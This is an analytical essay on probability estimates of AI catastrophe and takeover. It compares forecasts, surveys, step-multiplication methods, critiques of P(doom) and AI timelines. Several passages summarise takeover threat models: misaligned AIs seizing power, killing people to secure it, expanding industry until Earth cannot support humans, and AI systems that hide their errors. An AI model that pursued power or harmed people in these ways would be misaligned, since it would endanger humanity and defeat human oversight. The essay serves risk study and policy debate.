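Putting calendar dates on such figures requires a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose Christiano's 20% assumes that somebody builds powerful AI, which his wording leaves unclear, and that powerful AI arrives on the same dates as LEAP's AGI. There is then a 40% chance that it exists by the end of 2050. In all of those cases, Christiano's ten-year period will have ended by the end of 2060, so the chance that most humans will have died by then is at least 40% × 20%, or 8%. Systems that arrive between 2051 and 2060 could add up to 2.7 percentage points.

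Christiano's estimate also depended heavily on how humans respond. He put the takeover risk from systems that humans build at 15%, but at about 50% if people made no effort to avoid a takeover, though he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent assumption. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he still distinguished losing control from dying. Axios quotes him as writing that "most people could die" if humanity permanently loses control of superintelligence.

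In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. This figure accounts for the chance that sufficiently powerful AI won't arrive in that time. If he thought there was a 70% chance that it would, his estimate of the risk given arrival in that period would be about 50%.

Shlegeris mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen after a takeover. Greenblatt set out his estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, where he defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. If that happens, he gives a 25% chance of extinction and expects about 35% of people to die, on average, in the remaining cases. Across all cases, he expects about 50% of people to die.

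Greenblatt's 25% covers any extinction that an AI takeover causes within 300 years. Multiplying it by Shlegeris's 35% therefore gives an 8.75% probability that AI takes over within ten years and that extinction follows within three centuries. This is not the probability of extinction within ten years, because it includes cases such as AI taking over in 2035 and the last human dying in 2330.

On these figures, the probability that a takeover causes extinction within ten years is at most 8.75%. If the chance of takeover were spread evenly over the decade and extinction always came five years after takeover, only takeovers in the first five years would cause extinction within the decade, and the probability would be 4.4%. If extinction always came eleven years after takeover, the probability would be zero.

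Greenblatt's reasons suggest that the delay could vary widely. The largest part of his 25%, about 15 points, comes from AIs expanding industry until Earth can no longer support people. He adds about 5 points for killings that help the AIs win or keep power, and 4 points for AIs that actively want people dead. Killings during the takeover would come early, but the other deaths could come much later.

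He thinks survival is more likely than extinction because sparing humans would take little time and few resources. It would probably delay the industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare humans at about 85%. A commenter on the post put that chance at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

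The multiplication also assumes that the 25% holds for takeovers in the next ten years. Greenblatt argues that weaker AIs would find it harder to secure power without killing people, so an early takeover might be deadlier than average.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can break the risk into even smaller steps. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability of catastrophe by 2070 in six steps. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that plan with a realistic understanding of what power would let them do. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

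| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
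| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% without publishing new values for the steps. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using low and high values for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%.

Dividing 5.1% by the first step's 65% gives a risk of 7.9% conditional on that step, which still excludes any catastrophe after 2070. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* compares Carlsmith's 5% with a 15% estimate from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that held a contest on AI forecasts. That estimate assumed that AGI arrives and set no deadline for the catastrophe. The assumption that AGI arrives explains part of the gap, and the rest could reflect catastrophes after 2070 or real disagreement about the danger.

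Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each probability takes full account of the steps before it, but people often adjust too little. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a bad outcome requires three safeguards to fail. Each fails 90% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy, so each initially has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%, but the true probability is the average of 72.9% and 0.1%, or 36.5%. The right conditional probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89%, which rise because each failure is evidence that alignment is hard.

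Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He adds that the number of steps can determine the answer. A forecaster who gives every uncertain step about 50% gets 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six. When Soares tried both of Carlsmith's breakdowns, without changing his opinion in between, he got 77% from the three-step version (85%, 95% and 95%) and 69% from quick answers to the six-step version.

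Carlsmith had included the three-step version to guard against this problem, and his own numbers for it also came to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, since he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent. In his replies to Soares, he argued that some claims do need many things to go a certain way. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should multiply the probabilities. He suggested making whatever links the steps a separate step, which in the example above would mean first asking whether alignment is hard.

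A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound for this reason and thought the omitted routes might add a percentage point or two. Soares thought they mattered more, and showed how a chain of conditions for survival could make catastrophe look likely instead. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research community, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has only a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held.

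A later dispute shows how much leaving out a route can matter. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that no near miss leads people to shut it down, and 80% that it can then defeat humanity. These multiply to 2.6%, but he separately gave 8% to people misusing AI, about three times as much.

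Bentham's Bulldog explicitly made each probability conditional on the previous ones, but Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues that he still adjusted too little from one step to the next. Harms objects to taking a general "outside view" at each step, because by then the forecaster is reasoning about a very specific situation. Adjusting too little can also inflate a risk. If someone splits the next century into years and gives humanity a plausible-sounding 99% chance of surviving AI in each, the risk over the century comes to 63%.

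Harms also objects to a low P(doom) that depends on people stopping in time. If people build superintelligence and no near miss makes them shut it down, the other steps in Bentham's Bulldog's estimate give a 7.2% chance of doom. That conditional figure is more useful for deciding whether to stop.

Bates raised a different objection, about uncertainty in the steps themselves. In a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, multiplying the average answers for six steps gave a risk of 18.7%, given AGI. Bates then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the results fell below 3%. Bates presented their geometric mean, 1.6%, as the best estimate of the risk, although a few very low values can pull a geometric mean down sharply.

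The low results are real, but the geometric mean is the wrong way to turn them into a probability. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, they would expect 200 catastrophes in 1,000 worlds of the first kind and 2 in 1,000 of the second, or 202 in 2,000. Their probability is therefore 10.1%, the ordinary average, while the geometric mean is 2%. If the steps are independent, uncertainty about each one doesn't change the average of their product.

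If the estimates for the steps are positively correlated, the average is higher than the product of the separate averages. Bates's random draws removed any such correlation by combining one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment. Bates conceded that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When the same 42 people estimated the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%, much closer to 18.7% than to 1.6%.

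### Whether later arrival lowers the risk

A later deadline raises the probability of catastrophe by that date. If the deadline is fixed, a later arrival of advanced AI lowers that probability, but whether it also lowers the total probability of catastrophe depends on how R changes with the year of arrival.

This is easy to test with LEAP's figures, in which the chance of arrival is 20% in each of four periods: up to 2039, 2040–2050, 2051–2065 and 2066–2099. Assuming that catastrophe immediately follows arrival, the table compares a constant risk of 10% with a falling risk (20%, 10%, 6% and 4%) and a rising one (4%, 6%, 10% and 20%). All three give a total risk of 8%. The last two columns postpone every arrival date by ten years but keep the risk for each calendar period the same.

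| Risk given AGI | By 2050 | Total | By 2050, ten years later | Total, ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4% | 8% | 2.2% | 8% |
| Falling | 6% | 8% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Rising | 2% | 8% | 1.2% | 10.4% |

The probability of catastrophe by 2050 drops in every row. The total probability stays the same if the risk is constant, falls by nearly a third if later AGI is safer, and rises if later AGI is more dangerous, for example because more groups can build it. A forecaster who expects a ten-year delay to prevent catastrophe rather than postpone it has to show that the total falls.

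Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, and most of the survival probability in his three-step estimate came from having more time than he expected. Harms describes MIRI's greatest hope as a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. On this view, delay helps because of the research done in the meantime, so ten years in which nobody worked on alignment would help little. Carlsmith says in his replies that how hard alignment is has little to do with when AGI arrives. More time can still improve the chance of solving the problem.

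The survey evidence is thin. Bates found no significant difference in estimated risk between people who expected AGI before 2070 and those who expected it later, but only ten of the 42 respondents gave 2070 or later. The survey also compared different people, and someone who expects AGI late may be less worried about it for unrelated reasons. To learn whether forecasters think delay reduces the danger, a survey would have to ask each of them for two conditional probabilities, such as the risk if AGI arrives in 2030 and the risk if it arrives in 2060.

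## Published estimates with dates, and the case against using them

LEAP has come close to asking for such a pair of conditional probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the probability of a global catastrophe caused directly by AI under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

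Optimists and pessimists on the panel both explained the gap by saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk fivefold, because a world where progress turns out to be slow may be safer for other reasons too. For instance, AI that is hard to improve may also be hard to turn into a weapon.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

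Other groups have answered different questions. In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential security asked attending leaders for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study that MIT helped to run. They used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts estimated the probability that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

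Few individuals attach a date to their figure. Hubinger did when he gave "more than 10%" within a decade. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC that same month that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", although nobody knows how to estimate it. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, but his 50% has no deadline because the deaths could come later.

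At the other extreme, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan gave his P(doom) by 2050 as "literally zero" in an interview with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He expects AI to start improving itself within a year.

| Respondents | Date of answers | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | May–June 2026 | AI-caused global catastrophe | none | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
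| LEAP experts (median) | May–June 2026 | AI-caused global catastrophe | slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| LEAP experts (median) | May–June 2026 | AI-caused global catastrophe | rapid progress to 2030 | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| AIRO's four AI models (median) | September 10, 2026 | AI-caused global catastrophe | none | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
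| 59 existential-risk leaders (median) | February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | none | 25% before 2100 |
| Delphi experts (mean) | September–November 2025 | more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, from dangerous capabilities | no new safeguards | 21.5% by 2030 |
| Delphi experts (mean) | September–November 2025 | same as above | pragmatic safeguards | 12% by 2030 |
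| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | none stated | more than 10% within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | none stated | about 10% within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | everyone dies because of AI | none stated | about 50%, no deadline |
| Prakash Narayanan | November 2026 | "doom" | none stated | 0% by 2050 |

### Which estimates are comparable

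The estimates from LEAP's experts and AIRO's models come from similar, unconditional questions about the same event over the same horizons, so the gap between 2% and 6% by 2050 is mostly a real disagreement. Hubinger and Hinton also gave figures for the same event over the same span, but their agreement adds little evidence because Hinton was endorsing a number already in the news.

Most other pairs of rows differ in several ways at once. Cases where only one thing changes can show how much that difference matters. LEAP's answers provide three such cases, and *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* provides a fourth, from a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk all forecast the same event.

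| What changes | What stays the same | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | LEAP experts, by 2050 | 2% for a global catastrophe | 62% for at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 31 |
| Horizon | LEAP experts, global catastrophe | 0.3% by 2030 | 5% by 2100 | 17 |
| Condition | LEAP experts, global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% with slow progress | 10% with rapid progress | 5 |
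| Respondents | existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% from sceptics | 20% from the concerned group | 167 |

The choice of respondents can affect estimates more than anything else, although the 167-fold gap between the concerned group and the sceptics is close to the worst case, since the organizers picked people for their disagreement. The choice of event has the next largest effect. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless", and so reveal little about the world. Part of the spread exists because people answered different questions, but the concerned group and the sceptics answered the same one, so the gap between them does support her.

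The Delphi figure of 21.5% by 2030 is about seventy times LEAP's 0.3% for the same year, but the two define "catastrophe" differently. LEAP's definition requires roughly 800 million deaths, while the Delphi panel's can be met by one million deaths or by losses above $100 billion. A closer match is LEAP's question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives 15.5%, not far below 21.5%. The events still differ, because the Delphi definition has a higher death threshold but also includes harms such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

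Readers also can't add up the Delphi panel's answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody adds new safeguards. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were largely different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

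The panel may also overrepresent worried experts. Some volunteered through a public form, and each expert rated only the risks in their own speciality. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.

Selection is stronger still among the 59 leaders, because people who attend a summit on existential security have usually already concluded that the risk is serious. Their 25% should be compared with the 10% that LEAP's experts gave for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, not with LEAP's 5%, because the leaders' question also covered every cause, including nuclear war. The leaders' figure is still two and a half times as high. Some of that gap may come from futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which LEAP's definition excludes. One leader put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment,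 while another refused to call it disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future. The published answers don't show how much of the gap is due to selection.

Even Prakash Narayanan's P(doom) of zero depends on how doom is defined. He gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body and moved to silicon. Someone with the same expectations who counts that as the end of humanity could report a P(doom) of 5%.

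The choice of average also affects the estimates. The leaders' mean was 34%, nine points above their median, because a few very high answers pull a mean upwards. In a survey of AI researchers that asked about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, so part of the gap between their results may come from using different averages.

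### How AIRO produces its forecasts

AIRO replaces the human panel with four AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute picks the highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, all four came from two companies: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

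The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the weekly procedure. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the sources it relied on most. AIRO then publishes the median, which for four forecasts is the midpoint between the middle two. The questions run from six months ahead to 2100 and cover disempowerment and smaller harms, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

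AIRO also measures how the forecast risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk assuming the score is higher or lower than expected. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

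The institute's main argument for trusting the forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. That skill, like that of human forecasters, may not carry over to an unprecedented event in 2050 or 2100.

AIRO's figures may also partly repeat human ones, since models that search the web can find LEAP's forecasts and Hubinger's post. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) found signs of this even without web access. Kauk asked 241 models the AI researchers' undated question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments.

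Simple repetition doesn't fully explain Kauk's results, because estimates rose with the price of the model, a rough proxy for ability, from 7% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. Stronger models may estimate the risk more accurately, or they may have been trained on different writing about it. Because AIRO's models list their sources, a researcher could check how often they rely on published polls. Until someone does, treating AIRO's estimates as independent evidence risks counting the same human opinions twice.

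### A guess that looks like a measurement

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these estimates of existential risk. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024. In 2026 they reposted it with a preface in which they argued that the estimates had become no more rigorous. Their argument has five premises.

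1. A government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so with reasons that they could not reasonably reject.
2. A forecaster can support a probability in only three ways: with past observations, with a model of how the event comes about, or with personal judgment.
3. Past observations can't supply a probability of extinction by AI, because there is no reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to count.
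4. Nobody has a validated model that could supply one instead.
5. Personal judgment is all that remains, and putting it into numbers makes a guess look like a measurement.

They conclude that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy and actively mislead the people who receive them.

The essay concedes that premise 3 is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Car insurers can also make good estimates from past drivers, although the results might shift by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. Political events are harder to estimate. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that a Greek exit from the euro, though unprecedented, could still be compared with other failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is far more unusual than a Greek exit. Forecasters have compared it with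 animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these comparisons bears on whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

This premise is strongest against the estimates of Hubinger, Hinton and Irving. It is weaker against LEAP's, because a global catastrophe could come from an engineered pathogen that AI helped someone make, and pandemics have happened before. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly do not object to expected-value calculations for biological risks, but reject them for existential risk from AI.

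To illustrate premise 4, they use a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do so because he has worked out that the suspect is searching a known set of six busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroid impacts are a real example, since physics governs them completely, but there is no comparable theory of human society.

People trying to build models of AI risk largely agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the present. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. They trace the standard methods to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. In a fault tree, engineers start from a disaster such as core damage and work backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. They then multiply and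 add the probabilities of those failures to get the probability of the disaster. This requires them to list the ways of failing in advance, but AI systems in open-ended settings can fail in ways nobody has listed, and can hide their errors. Jackson and colleagues still expect progress, especially on modeling misuse in cyberattacks and weapons, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor consider useful models of existential risk infeasible.

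Irving's 50% illustrates premise 5. According to Glavred's Russian-language news report *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he had concluded some years earlier that the risk was between 10% and 90% and that he could not narrow it further. He then decided that the honest thing to do was to take the middle. Irving says he isn't claiming precision, but a headline that prints "50%" omits how he chose the number.

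In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe the Delphi study's percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and call 10% a reference level for comparing risks. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require action. A regulator who followed that reasoning would be treating expert beliefs as if they were accident rates.

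Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers to justify public policy, not to forecasting in general, and they do not accuse forecasters of dishonesty. Narayanan advises LEAP, and the essay accepts that companies and other private decision-makers may find forecasts of existential risk useful. Premise 1 is the part of their policy argument most open to challenge. They apply it to restrictions, such as a ban on releasing open AI models, that burden people who may reject the forecast. But allowing a release also exposes people to a risk that they may reasonably reject. If neither side can prove its probability, the premise gives no clear reason to favour the side that wants no restriction.

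### Separating ignorance from chance

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also thinks one number hides too much. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes replacing it with several, using Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics that keeps ignorance separate from randomness.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. One of the six faces is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two faces are known not to have stars, so a star has a Plausibility of 4/6. A player who had to name a probability might say 1/3, since one of the three faces seen has a star.

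A forecaster can describe a catastrophe in the same way, with three numbers that sum to 1. C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then:

> Belief = C, Plausibility = 1 − N, Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Two people can give the same probability and mean very different things by it. The first two rows below are Lohn's. The third applies the same formulas to Irving's range, interpreted as 10% certainty on each side and 80% ignorance.

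| Forecaster | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Almost wholly ignorant | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Irving | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The triplets can also show where two people disagree. They might give probabilities of 0.1% and 25% even though both have a Belief of only 0.0005. They agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, but differ on how strong the case against it is and on how much they don't know.

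The method runs into trouble when an analyst combines experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The analyst must first decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they mean certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts' agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so the figure for catastrophe rises to 0.03 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.042.

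| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

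The same two experts' estimates can thus yield a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's own figure because the calculation assumes an unstated starting point of 50%. Against that starting point, 15% and 20% are both evidence of safety, and two independent pieces of such evidence reinforce each other. If both experts had instead started from a base rate of 1%, their figures would both be evidence of danger, and Bayes' theorem would combine them into about 81%. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives an answer between their own.

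Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results. The inputs are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. Plausibility is also little help in setting priorities, because any disaster that nobody can rule out scores close to 1. Lohn's practical suggestion doesn't require the mathematics. It is that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

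### Forecasts and scenarios

In a column that the Financial Times first published on September 23, 2026, the economist Tim Harford asks what the numbers are for. He observes that people make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation, as well as to guide decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Because they gave little thought to whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles, their figures might have been exactly right and still useless to the company.

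Harford suspects that swapping P(doom) figures may be a way to avoid serious conversations about how to regulate AI and prevent harm. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, similarly urges readers to examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures.

A recent paper from Harvard's Belfer Center illustrates the alternative. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), co-author Stephen Casper describes the paper as a "pre-mortem", a study of a disaster before it happens. The team imagined an AI-assisted terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and considered how it might happen. They concluded that the attackers would probably use either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight one, which anybody can download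 and run. That conclusion points to specific safeguards, which a percentage alone would not do. But a government can't work out from a scenario how much to spend on those safeguards when it also has to prepare for pandemics and earthquakes with the same money.

### Decisions without a stated number

Defenders of P(doom) reply that every decision about a risk implies a probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. On average, it saves more than it costs if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A government that accepts these figures, cares only about average costs and still refuses to pay is acting as if the chance were 1% or less. Insurers already make decisions like this. Carpenter (2026) writes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required them to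 price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for severe AI risks.

The reply refutes the view that refusing to estimate a risk is neutral. It also shows when the exact number doesn't matter. Forecasters who put the risk at 2% and 6% would both buy the safeguard, so they can leave their disagreement unresolved, but one who put it at 0.12% would not buy it.

However, a decision shows only which side of a threshold someone's estimate is on, and gives no reason to believe the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that a government acts as if the risk were below 1% while denying that anybody can justify a figure of 10%. The reply is weakest for extinction. If a government values humanity's survival a thousand times as highly as the $10 trillion, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.001%. Almost everybody in the debate gives an estimate above that, apart from those who answer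 zero, so the decision depends mostly on the value placed on survival and hardly on the forecast. The same calculation could justify spending heavily on defence against an alien invasion, unless someone can show that its probability is below even that threshold, which requires the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing.

### Scoring smaller harms

Unlike a forecast of human extinction, a forecast of a smaller disaster can be scored. Harford counts this among AIRO's advantages, since losses of money or of a limited number of lives are observable and might reveal something about larger risks. LEAP's experts gave the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage about a 15% chance by 2031. The superforecasters gave it 70% by 2050 and, with the same timing, about 17% by 2031.

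Other questions will be settled sooner. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert forecast $25 billion if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A forecaster who does badly on many such questions deserves less trust on the larger ones. This partly answers the complaint that no method behind p(doom) estimates has been tested.

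One gap in the test is that people can disagree about what happened. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the company had already released them. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compares forecasts from two prediction platforms, including forecasts of an AI disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. A reader wondered whether the fall in technology shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek's model went viral would qualify.

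A more serious problem is that small harms may not show which side is right about large ones. Superforecasters gave the event with 50 deaths a slightly higher chance than experts did, but in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament they gave extinction by AI a far lower chance. If the smaller disaster happens, both groups will have expected it, so neither will have reason to move towards the other on extinction.

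Some LEAP panelists expect early warnings to lead to protective rules before AI can kill a tenth of humanity. On their view, a deadly accident in 2029 might be a reason to lower the forecast for 2050. Scoring forecasts therefore works best for harms that people can observe, such as cyberattacks and infrastructure failures.

### Numbers in place of words

The last reply is that describing the risk in words is worse than using numbers. Tetlock found that many experts made predictions too vague to be wrong, and Harford gives the example of an expert who warns that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis". A person who puts existential catastrophe at 0.12% and one who puts it at 20% could both call it "a real risk that deserves attention" and believe that they agree. Stating their numbers would show them that they disagree and give them a difference to explain.

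Numbers can expose disagreements that vague words hide, but only when they are quoted with their original event and date. The institute's launch post for AIRO says Dario Amodei put a 25% chance on human extinction "within the next few decades", although his figure did not specify extinction. The post then contrasts this with LEAP's 2% for a global catastrophe by 2050. Comparing a vague event with a precise one in this way can create an apparent disagreement.

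A precise number can also make its author seem to know more than they do. AIRO gives 12.3% for 2100, although its models' estimates differ fivefold even for 2050. Harford gives AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%, while the launch post gives 6%. Since the dashboard updates weekly, both could have been correct when written. The decimal place in 12.3% is not informative, and "roughly one in eight, with the models far apart" would be more accurate.

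## Why timeline forecasts span decades

A date, like a percentage, can look too precise, so careful forecasters give an interval. For advanced AI, that interval often covers several decades.

Even people who expect AI to advance quickly can give wide intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, describes Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

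His colleague Eli Lifland made a similarly shaped forecast for an earlier milestone, AI that can take over all the coding at a leading AI company. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 10% date is five years before his median, and his 90% date is more than fifty years after it.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

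The AI Futures Project tracks several milestones, including an automated coder, which can replace an AI company's whole programming staff, and a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace its human researchers too. Kokotajlo's forecast above is for another milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, which the project treats as AGI. Both men's medians moved earlier during 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
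|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

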